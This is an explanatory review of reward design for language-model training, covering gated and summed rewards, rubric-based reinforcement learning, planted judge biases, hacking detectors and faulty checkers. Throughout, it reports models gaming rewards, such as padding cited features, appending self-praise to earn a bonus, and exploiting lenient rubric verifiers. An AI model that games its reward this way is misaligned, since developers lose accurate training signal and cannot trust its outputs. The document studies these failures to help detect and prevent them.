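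The gate is much weaker when a prompt has several instructions, because an answer needs to pass only one check to qualify for the bonus. If a prompt has five instructions worth 1 point each, a poor answer that follows all five earns 4.5, while a good one that follows four earns 5. The policy can then earn more by ignoring an instruction if that makes the answer good enough for the bonus.

The preference reward restored most of the lost AlpacaEval score, but the model kept only about half of its gain on IFEval and a quarter of its gain on IFBench. The preference reward may not have caused the IFBench drop. In another experiment in the paper, a model trained with GRPO on instruction checks alone, using a different set of prompts, scored only 30.6. The choice of prompts or the length of training could explain much of the difference.

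In that other experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues also compared two ways of using the same checks, training the preference-trained Tülu model on one set of prompts with either GRPO or DPO. GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval, compared with 79.7 for DPO, but the gap on IFBench was only 1.3 points. The two methods also trained on answers from different sources, since GRPO used the policy's own answers and DPO used pairs written by five other models.

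### Adding checks to a reward model

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, added checks to an existing reward model, ArmoRM. Their system first decides from the prompt which checks to run. To check facts, a language model lists the points on which two answers differ, gathers evidence on those points alone, and scores each answer. This takes far fewer searches than checking every claim. For instructions about length or format, a language model writes a short program to test each one. The system then adds the results to ArmoRM's score, with every weight set to 1. Even with equal weights, a score that varies more between answers has more influence on the total.

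ArmoRM picked the better of two answers 56.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent for the combined system with GPT-4o mini doing the checking. The checking procedure mattered more than the additional model. When GPT-4o mini scored the answers without gathering evidence or writing programs, its accuracy on the factual comparisons in RM-Bench was 55.4 percent, compared with 73.1 percent for the full system. Searching Google for evidence worked slightly worse overall than relying on GPT-4o mini's built-in knowledge.

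Peng and colleagues then used a cheaper version of the system to train a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. As in the constrained version of DPO, the combined score decided which answer in each pair should win. The model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the training pairs consisted of the best and worst of each eight:

| Source of preferences | TriviaQA | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
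| None (starting model) | 54.8 | 43.3 | 5.2 |
| ArmoRM | 51.6 | 52.7 | 6.0 |
| ArmoRM and checks | 55.3 | 58.2 | 6.1 |

Training on ArmoRM's preferences alone made the model less accurate on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. Adding the checks prevented this without lowering the model's score on MT-Bench, which tests general quality. The prompts and the training method stayed the same, so the checks account for the difference. When the answers came from an existing dataset instead, the checks helped less, and ArmoRM alone did better on three of seven tests.

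A plain sum did no visible harm here, while the instruction checks badly damaged the Tülu model. One difference is that the preference score was part of the reward here from the start, but the amount of optimisation probably matters as well. A policy has much less opportunity to find answers like the bold keywords during DPO on a fixed set of pairs than during 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

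### Does a gate help?

Two studies from 2026 put a gate inside the reward and got very different results. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) scored each step of a model's reasoning on seven qualities. The gate used two of these scores, which measured whether the step followed from the earlier ones and whether retrieved documents supported it. If both were at least 0.5, the reward for the step was a weighted average of all seven scores. Otherwise it was the lower of those two scores. The gate was meant for steps such as "The capital of Qatar is Dubai", which can fit into an argument even though the first relevant document contradicts it.

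A 3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward was no more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO, but the gate had little chance to make a difference. The total reward was 3 times the final answer's correctness score, plus up to 0.5 for format and up to 1 for the steps. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a wrong answer earns at most 1.5 in total, so its steps can never make it outscore a correct one. The policy wrote only two answers to each question, and in that case GRPO uses which reward is higher and ignores the size of the difference. The gate could therefore change an update only when both answers were right or both were wrong, and then only by reversing their order.

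The gate also sometimes gave a higher reward to a step that failed it than to one that passed. A step that scored 0.49 on both gating qualities received a reward of 0.49, while one that scored 0.5 on both and zero on everything else received 0.2. Comparing the gated reward with ordinary GRPO cannot isolate the effect of gating, because ordinary GRPO used none of the seven scores. The obvious test would be to compare it with an ungated sum of the same scores.

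*AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) compared a gate with a sum. The model first writes a short hidden plan, in which it labels the request as harmless, an attempt to get harmful content, or an attempt to extract hidden instructions, and states whether it will answer or refuse. A program compares the label with the known type of the prompt. A safe answer after a correct plan earns 2 points, a safe answer after an incorrect plan loses 0.5, and an unsafe answer after a correct plan loses 2. So if someone asks how to get opioids without a prescription, a refusal earns the full 2 points only if the model has labelled the request as an attempt to get harmful content.

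The gate gives zero reward for all other combinations. After an incorrect plan, an unsafe answer therefore gets a higher gate reward (0) than a safe one (−0.5). The model also receives separate rewards for safety, helpfulness, the plan and the format, and the safety reward may reverse this ordering.

Jampani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on 300 harmful requests, 300 attempts to extract hidden instructions and 300 harmless requests:

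| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example plans and answers only | 26.7% | 10.0% | 56.0% |
| Rewards for answers, no plan | 20.5% | 15.6% | – |
| Rewards for plans and answers, summed | 24.0% | 11.0% | 58.0% |
| Rewards for plans and answers, gated | 11.6% | 2.0% | 72.2% |

The last two rows use the same starting model, data and component rewards, so the gate is the only intended difference. The gate leads by a wide margin, but the sum may have been a weak baseline. It barely improved on the example answers, and it stopped fewer harmful requests than training without a plan. The gated figures are averages over three training runs, while the summed figures come from a single result. The gate also gave much more reward to safe answers with correct plans, and a sum with heavier weights on safety and planning might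 have closed some of the gap. Jampani and colleagues tried six settings for the gate's reward values, and the gate beat the sum on harmless requests in all six and on harmful requests in five.

The two studies are compatible. In *AUDITPLAN*, the gate's rewards were large enough to change which answers scored best, and the model started with the wrong label on nearly half of the prompts. It also wrote eight answers per prompt, so each group could easily contain both correct and incorrect plans. Choosing the right label also directly helps with the behaviour the tests measured. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the reward for the final answer outweighed the gate, and the test measured only whether the final answer was right.

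Gates seem most useful when a model could otherwise earn reward by cheating. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined a verifier's reward with one from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the policy's answers from human ones. On a coding task where cheating was easy to learn and easy to spot, cheating answers still earned a positive reward when the two rewards were added, but none when they were multiplied. On bug fixing, adding and multiplying worked about equally well. *VeriGate* (2026) also found that its gated design did better than adding the verifier's result to the score for every reasoning step.

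During preference training, StepFun gives zero reward to any answer with an invented reference or link, whereas it only penalizes answers that switch languages or sound too certain. With this gate, a high preference score can't offset a made-up journal article, as it might if the article incurred only a small penalty. The gate doesn't reward good references, though, so the policy could also satisfy it by citing nothing.

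### Limiting what the judge can overrule

Zhang and colleagues had more success applying their rule when choosing between finished answers. Four trained models answered each question, and the system returned the most common answer by default. An LLM judge could replace it with another answer only if that answer appeared word for word in the retrieved documents and the most common one did not. If neither appeared there, the system could use a newly derived answer that did.

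On 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, this rule got 52 right, compared with 47 for the judge alone and 46 for choosing the most common answer. In a further test of 30 questions, the rule got 8 right, the judge 3 and choosing the most common answer 6. In that test, the rule replaced the most common answer eight times and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

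These differences involve a handful of questions, and restricting the judge explains only part of them. Four of the eight replacements were newly derived answers, so the system also benefited from an extra attempt at the question. Requiring an exact match protects against confident mistakes by the judge, but it also rejects correct answers worded differently from the documents.

### Ranking answers without an exchange rate

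A developer can also protect one quality from another during training by ranking the goals. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, first train a separate specialist model for each goal, such as correctness or brevity. For every answer the main model writes, they find the highest-priority goal that the answer falls short on and train the model towards that goal's specialist. They also remove the parts of the update that would work against a higher-priority specialist. This method did better than choosing a specialist at random, which is a fairly weak baseline.

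When a developer combines ranked goals into a single reward, the reward can easily fail to preserve the ranking. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose research ideas and grades them on five primary and four secondary criteria, worth 1 point each. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, only the primary ones count. Otherwise all nine count, to encourage progress early in training. An idea that meets all five primary criteria therefore earns 5 points, less than the 7 earned by one that meets only three primary criteria and all four secondary ones.

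*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces POLPO, a method that ranks answers without setting priorities among checks. It ranks one answer above another only if the first passes every check the second passes and at least one more. Suppose one program passes tests 1 and 2, another passes only test 1, and a third passes only test 3. POLPO ranks the first program above the second but doesn't rank either against the third. It uses DPO's formula to calculate the score the policy implicitly gives each answer, then trains the policy to make the known rankings more likely, leaving the order of the other pairs open.

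One test of POLPO used a small programming puzzle. The program had to print "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and each input from 1 to 60 was a separate check. POLPO needed about 100,000 attempts to learn to write a fully correct program at least 90 percent of the time. Training with a reward given only when a program passed every check did not reach that rate in 512,000 attempts, because the policy almost never received the reward.

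Training with a reward for the share of checks passed reached the target in only some runs. When the numbers were 3 and 11, it produced programs that passed 98 percent of checks on average but almost always failed on 33, the only input divisible by both. Gains on many checks could outweigh a small loss on one. Similarly, a model could have a low average rate of false claims and still give wrong doses for children.

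The gains were smaller with language models. On short Python problems, a 4-billion-parameter model passed every test 67.9 percent of the time with POLPO and 66.6 percent with the share-of-checks reward. On prompts with up to five instructions, it followed all of them 61.3 percent of the time with POLPO and 57.1 percent with the share-of-checks reward. But ordinary DPO on the same rankings reached 61.0 percent, so POLPO's way of combining the rankings added little on this task.

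POLPO's ranking doesn't trade one check off against another, but there was still a trade-off in the trained model's results. On maths problems with extra instructions, a small model that answered without a reasoning stage followed every instruction 81.4 percent of the time after POLPO training, compared with 55.7 percent after training with the reward for passing every check. Its maths accuracy was lower after POLPO training, at 26.9 percent compared with 31.4 percent. The share of answers that got the maths right and followed every instruction was nearly the same, at 21.4 percent with POLPO and 20.2 percent with the other reward.

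Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that POLPO learns nothing from a group in which no answer beats another. Such groups become more likely as a developer adds checks. If every check were an independent coin toss, one of two answers would beat the other 63 percent of the time with two checks, 11 percent with ten and under 1 percent with twenty. Real checks tend to pass or fail together, so the decline should be slower.

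The experiments used only pass-or-fail checks, but a developer could add a preference score as another criterion. None of the three answers about antibiotics would then beat another, because the more truthful an answer is, the lower its preference score. If the policy also wrote a corrected version of the friendly answer, that version would beat both the original friendly answer and the plain one. It still wouldn't beat the warm answer with half its claims wrong, which has the highest preference score.

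## How do models meet a rule's wording while missing its purpose?

Suppose a developer writes four criteria for grading answers to the question "Do antibiotics cure a cold?" The answer must say that antibiotics won't help, explain that viruses cause colds, suggest rest and fluids, and state when to see a doctor. Training on this rubric can go wrong in two ways. The verifier may mark the criterion about viruses as met when the answer never mentions them. Or an answer may meet all four criteria but also claim that zinc cures a cold overnight. The verifier makes no mistake in the second case, because the rubric has no criterion about false claims.

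Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, measured these failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). A stronger verifier wrongly gave credit much less often, but it couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the model from before training.

### When the verifier gives credit too easily

Scale AI's researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a verifier marked as met. The researchers trained on each subject twice, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and kept the other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini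 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the trained models' answers against the same rubrics.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the verifier now marked as met but hadn't 25 steps earlier. They defined the *exploitation rate* as

weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the health assistant gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent. A criterion that only two judges reject doesn't raise the rate, so the measure is cautious.

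| Training verifier | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the exploitation rate could overstate how much the policy learned to exploit the verifier. A verifier's random mistakes also produce new credits, and these would make up a growing share once genuine improvements ran out. But an outside test also suggests exploitation. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the medical model trained with the weak verifier rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain, falling to 27.7 percent by step 450 while its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9 percent and stayed close to it. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same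 rise of about 25 points in the medical exploitation rate.

The panel can be wrong too. The researchers tested its members and both verifiers on answers that medical and science experts had marked, using macro-F1, a score that gives passes and fails equal weight. Panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong verifier about 80 and the weak one about 75. The strong verifier did about as well as the panel members, so some of the 15 to 21 percent may be cases where the verifier was right.

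In *Rubric Dropout*, a later study with Scale AI researchers, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a steeper decline in science. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o mini as the verifier and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade it on separate benchmarks. The model's science score peaked at 67.5 percent and fell to about 46 percent by step 600. In medicine, its score under Sonnet's grades peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o mini gave it on the same benchmark rose to 72 percent.

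### Three recurring mistakes

Scale AI's researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits from their four runs. They had GPT-5.4 explain why the verifier had gone wrong each time, then sorted the explanations into three groups. The examples here apply them to the health assistant:

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion is enough | 36% | Explains that antibiotics don't treat colds and that overuse breeds resistance | "Antibiotics won't treat your cold." |
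| Unstated content is assumed | 35% | Tells the user to see a doctor if a fever lasts more than three days | "Keep an eye on your temperature." |
| A loose match of topic is enough | 29% | Gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol | "Too much paracetamol can damage your liver." |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy kept receiving the same kinds of undeserved credit rather than new ones.

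The verifier's most common mistake, a third of the total, was to pass an answer that met only one half of a two-part criterion. The grading instructions already required every part to be met, so repeating that instruction probably won't help much. Splitting the criterion in two should help more. Likewise, the health assistant's developer could ask for "a maximum dose in grams per day", so that an answer merely on the right topic is less likely to pass.

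### When the rubric leaves something out

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an incomplete rubric. A model asked for the capital of France correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

To see how much such gaps matter, Scale AI's researchers took the medical model trained with the strong verifier and compared its answers to 500 prompts with those of the starting model. When the panel judged with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same three models judged without them, they preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

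| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Factual correctness fell by 0.85, but the rating scale counted errors, so the share of the model's claims that were true didn't necessarily fall. An answer with no false claims earned a 7, one with one or two earned a 5, and one with five or more earned a 1. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long, which gave them more chances to include errors. The judges also had instructions to favour a short, accurate answer over a longer list with several errors, which may have widened the gap in overall preference. The errors still matter, because correct statements elsewhere in an answer don't help a patient who acts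 on a wrong dose.

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what the verifier has to check. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried about 90 percent of the weight. Criteria for avoiding something carried less than 9 percent, and those for checking that the content was correct carried only 3.6 percent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met by the model being trained rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

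This link is correlational. When the model met more inclusion criteria on a prompt, its answer also tended to be longer and contain more false claims, though its error rate showed no such pattern. Scale AI's researchers didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics to test whether the imbalance causes the decline.

### Easy points can hide a missed decision

The way a developer adds up the criteria may also contribute to the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B model trained on summed medical criteria. When asked about a baby with a fever, the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had set for the case. One of them required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in verbose text.

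When a reward adds up scores for separate items, correct advice about urgency may add no more to the total than a reminder to drink water, although advice about urgency takes much more medical judgement. The researchers tested the reward by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

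They then trained models on the same criteria but combined the verdicts differently. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each case, and appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
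| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42 percent shorter but hardly changed appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, and using a single score for the whole rubric recovered slightly more. Gunjal and colleagues also found that letting a judge weigh the whole rubric worked slightly better than adding up the scores for each criterion.

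All the reward-trained models in the table still scored far below the starting model on appropriateness, though a DeepSeek model, not a doctor, scored the answers. The reward still sums the scores of the rewritten groups, so a policy can raise it by adding material that satisfies another group. The problem also depends on the task, since training on a summed reward raised appropriateness by 16 points in creative and general writing.

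### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it's hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting a known bias. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

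Each of the four runs had a different planted bias: a preference for certain words, a particular layout, phrases that bless the reader, or self-praise. In the self-praise run, the health assistant could earn the bonus by ending every reply with "This is a complete and medically accurate answer."

Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature already correlated with good answers early in training. On HealthBench, hacking began at step 68 for blessings, which were about equally common in good and bad answers, and at step 460 for self-praise, which was less common in good answers. The same ordering held on an instruction-following dataset, but each dataset had only three cases. If the pattern is general, the most dangerous biases may be ones that look harmless, such as a preference for tidy summaries,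 because good answers often include such summaries anyway.

After that, hacking spread faster when the model could produce the feature more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required layout only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. Exploitation of the layout bias grew much more slowly.

Self-praise did the most damage on HealthBench. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. With the blessing bias it scored 43.2, so it lost most of the gain from ordinary training. Its score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, was 10.7, compared with 10.6 after ordinary training, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the problem.

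Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect hacking from the training log. It can read the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often it appears and estimates when it took hold. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the reference point in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the other. Simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed the hacking in three runs.

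All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The planted features are also easy to count once someone suspects them. A verifier that gives credit when only half of a two-part criterion is met is much harder to detect, because the content differs in each case.

### Better verifiers and earlier stopping

The most direct remedy for wrong credits is a stronger verifier. In Scale AI's experiments, GPT-5.4 compared each trained model with its starting model without using a rubric. The strong verifier reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the better science model still won only 37.6 percent of comparisons with its starting model. Stronger judges can also be expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, the outside judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so the researchers used it only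 for periodic tests.

A developer who can't afford a strong verifier could stop training before the weak one does much harm. Scale AI's researchers propose the *self-internalisation gap* as a signal for when to stop. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable the policy makes those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it.

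Both averages are per word fragment. If they are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. A gap close to zero means that the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in its prompt. That is hard to reach. The starting model earned a panel score of 0.75 with the medical rubrics in its prompt, but training with the weak verifier never raised the score above 0.38 when the rubrics were not in the prompt.

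In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training verifier's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when the panel's score began to fall. Calculating the gap requires no outside judge, but the policy has to generate thousands of extra answers at each check.

Stopping on time made only a small difference in these experiments. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 percent of the panel reward, while using the training verifier's score to decide when to stop lost between 0.45 and 1.81 percent. A stopping signal would help more in a run like the one in *Rubric Dropout* that lost 21 points in science, but nobody has reported testing the gap there.

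The gap also can't show whether a rubric is incomplete, because it measures how closely the policy has learned to write for that rubric. With the strong verifier, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the starting model.

### Penalising errors and changing the rubric

Adding a small penalty for errors may not do much to fix a rubric that mostly rewards inclusion. Suppose a rubric gives 4 percent of its weight to having no false claims and about 5 percent to each of 19 facts. A sentence that adds one of those facts and the response's first false claim still raises the score by about one percentage point. Further false claims don't lower the score, because the accuracy criterion has already failed. A fact-checker used as a gate would avoid both problems, within the limits described earlier.

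A penalty for an error works only if someone anticipates the error or notices it during training. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the developers of DR Tulu, a research agent, used a system that generates new negative rules as hacking appears during training.

In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) test a more elaborate version. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote. If the policy has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a ban on the exploit. Any answer that breaks a ban gets zero reward. If the judge finds no exploit, it looks for an important difference in quality between the two answers and adds a criterion to capture it.

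In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the output be "a script". The policy wrote Python code. The judge then added a criterion that the output must be a broadcast script, not a programming script.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with several versions of the method:

| Rubric during training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
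| Fixed | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Fixed, with two general rules against hacking | 2.4 | 82.0 | 64.9 |
| Updated without reference answers (Online Rubrics) | 3.2 | 79.0 | 61.1 |
| Repairs only, bans added to the weighted average | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Repairs only, bans give zero reward | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Repairs and sharper criteria (CARE) | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

All three scores improved when the bans became vetoes instead of items in the average, because the policy could no longer offset an exploit with points earned elsewhere. A mistaken ban also does more harm as a veto, so the judge has to recognise exploits reliably. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1 percent of the judge's decisions when it had a reference answer and 67.1 percent when it didn't. Updating the rubric isn't enough by itself, as Online Rubrics did worse than a fixed rubric on two of the three tests.

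The policy trained on fixed rubrics did best against GPT-4.1's answers at around step 100 and then got worse. The two general rules delayed the decline until about step 220. CARE was still improving at step 300, when it won 47 percent of comparisons. This measure favours CARE somewhat, because its new criteria came from comparisons with GPT-4.1's answers. But training the model directly on those answers worked much less well, so copying them doesn't explain the gain. The run was also short. Each prompt came up about three times, so no rubric was revised more than a few times.

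Longer runs could bring other problems. Shan and Shao (2026) warn in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that updating the policy and its criteria together can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift. Changing criteria also make the reward harder to interpret. In CARE's training, stricter criteria may have caused the temporary drops in reward around steps 100 and 200, so a falling reward didn't necessarily mean worse answers.

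A method that takes less work is to leave the rubric as written but ignore some of its criteria at random. Yang, Guo and colleagues ignore 30 to 50 percent of them at each step, so that a shortcut tied to one criterion doesn't raise the score every time. All the answers to a prompt face the same criteria within a step, which keeps their scores comparable. With about half the criteria removed, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4 percent in science over the last third of training, compared with 50.4 percent with the full rubric. In medicine, the averages were 30.1 and 28.2 percent. Random removal slowed the decline in science but didn't stop it, as the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The method also can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

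### Using a program where one will do

A rubric often mixes criteria that a program could check with criteria that need judgement. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLR3, a method that separates the two. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts a value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. For the rest, a language model grades the answer against a written reference.

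For the health assistant, the extractor would copy the dose from the answer, and a program would look it up in the table of licensed doses. The extractor isn't given the correct dose, so it can't fill in a number that the answer left out. RLR3 also marks some criteria as essential, and an answer that fails one earns nothing, however many of the additional criteria it meets.

The researchers tested RLR3 on questions about images, such as counting objects and reading charts. They built 1,000 bad answers and measured how often the grader wrongly gave credit:

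| Kind of bad answer | With program checks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |

The programs prevented about a seventh to a quarter of the wrong credits in each group. Accuracy on ordinary answers was almost the same with and without them (95.0 and 95.3 percent), so a test on those answers would have missed the benefit.

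The program compares values exactly, but the language model that extracts them can still make mistakes. When answers were written to fool the grader, the wrong-credit rate was 21.4 percent on criteria with a program check and 13.7 percent on the others. This shows that a program can't correct a value the extractor misread, but it doesn't show that judges are safer, because the two groups contain different criteria. Letting the extractor see the correct values raised the overall rate for these answers from 18.0 to 22.4 percent.

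Models trained with RLR3 scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, on average across 15 benchmarks, than models rewarded only for the final answer. RLR3 also added intermediate criteria, rescaled the scores and let failure on an essential criterion override the others, so the gain can't be attributed to the program checks alone. Language models outside the training loop generated its rubrics. Yu and colleagues call this a limitation because those models may omit steps that a good answer needs, and checking the remaining criteria more accurately won't restore them.

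## Can a faulty checker be spotted before training?

To measure reward hacking directly, a developer has to compare the reward each answer received with the reward it should have received. The correct reward is usually unknown, since a developer who could compute it would train on it. Researchers therefore have to rely on benchmarks and panels of stronger models, which have errors of their own, or on deliberately planted biases, which cover only the faults someone chose to plant.

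In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used a task where a program can compute the deserved reward exactly. They tested several faulty checkers before training, then trained a model with each one. The tests predicted fairly well which checkers would cause trouble, but not how much trouble they would cause.

### A task with exact scores

The task is to explain decisions about what an AI agent may do, such as whether it may send an email. A list of access rules allows or blocks each request according to ten features, including the user's role, the destination and whether the request contains credentials. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out the decision for all of them. The model is given the request, the rules and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision. The program then computes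 whether each feature the model cites mattered to the decision.

A simpler set of rules might use three features of a message: the sender (intern or manager), the destination (inside or outside the company) and whether it contains a password. The only rule blocks messages that carry a password outside. If an intern sends a password outside, the destination and the password together guarantee a block, whoever the sender is, but neither is enough alone. They form a *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of features that determines the decision whatever the other features are, and none of which can be left out. A decision can have more than one such reason. For example, a message that has no password and stays inside the company is allowed, and either fact alone is enough to guarantee that.

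An explanation's exact score combines precision, the share of cited features that belong to a minimal sufficient reason, with recall, the share of one such reason that it covers. The score is their harmonic mean, minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. For the intern's message, the exact score and two faulty checks give:

| Features cited | Exact score | Do the features guarantee the decision? | Is the decision right? |
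|---|---|---|---|
| Destination and password | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Destination only | 0.67 | Less than 1 | 1 |

The first faulty check, the sufficiency check, can't detect padding, because adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient reason insufficient. The second faulty check doesn't use the reasons at all.

### Two measurements before training

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven kinds of faulty checker, each with one part of the exact scoring broken. Besides the two in the table, one rewarded recall without precision, one randomly misread which features an answer cited, one confused similar features, and one was missing a rule. The seventh used an LLM judge to pick out the cited features.

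Most of the checkers were tested on prepared explanations of 60 requests. Some explanations gave exactly the right reason, while others gave half of it, cited every feature, cited only irrelevant ones, gave no reason or stated the wrong decision. *Selection error* is the chance that a checker gives the higher score to the worse of two answers, with a tie counting as half an error. The *gap* is the checker's average score minus the average exact score, so a positive gap means the checker scores answers too high on average.

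In the example with three features, the decision check ties on all three pairs, so its selection error is 50 percent. The sufficiency check ties on one pair and gets the other two right, so its selection error is 17 percent. In the real test, selection error was 50.4 percent for the decision check and 20.8 percent for the sufficiency check. Selection error matters because methods like GRPO subtract the group's average score, so a checker that scores every answer 0.3 too low produces the same update as an accurate one.

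### What the faulty checkers did in training

The team trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each checker. The model had already learned from example explanations and scored 0.731 on new sets of rules. The audit figures below come from a second test, on the rules used in training, which is why the decision check has a slightly different selection error. Two scores in the last column mean two training runs:

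| Checker used in training | Selection error | Gap | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Similar features confused | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| 5% of features misread | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| 15% of features misread | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% of features misread | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
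| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |

Training with the exact checker raised the average score to 0.871. In the first run with the sufficiency check, the trained model averaged 0.940 on that check for new rules, while its exact score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its reasons. In one late answer, it cited eight features to explain a blocked email, five of them irrelevant, and the check gave it full marks. Its answers didn't get longer, so a developer watching only their length would have missed the padding.

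The decision check gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps. The prompt states the decision, so almost every answer repeated it correctly and whole groups of answers earned the same reward.

The LLM judge did no measurable harm, but this was a single run with one judge. The missing rule was also harmless on average. Removing the most important rule from one set changed 10 percent of that set's decisions, but it rarely changed which of two explanations ranked higher. This would not reassure the health assistant's developer much, because a dose table with one outdated entry would also rank most pairs correctly while training the model to give the wrong dose of that drug.

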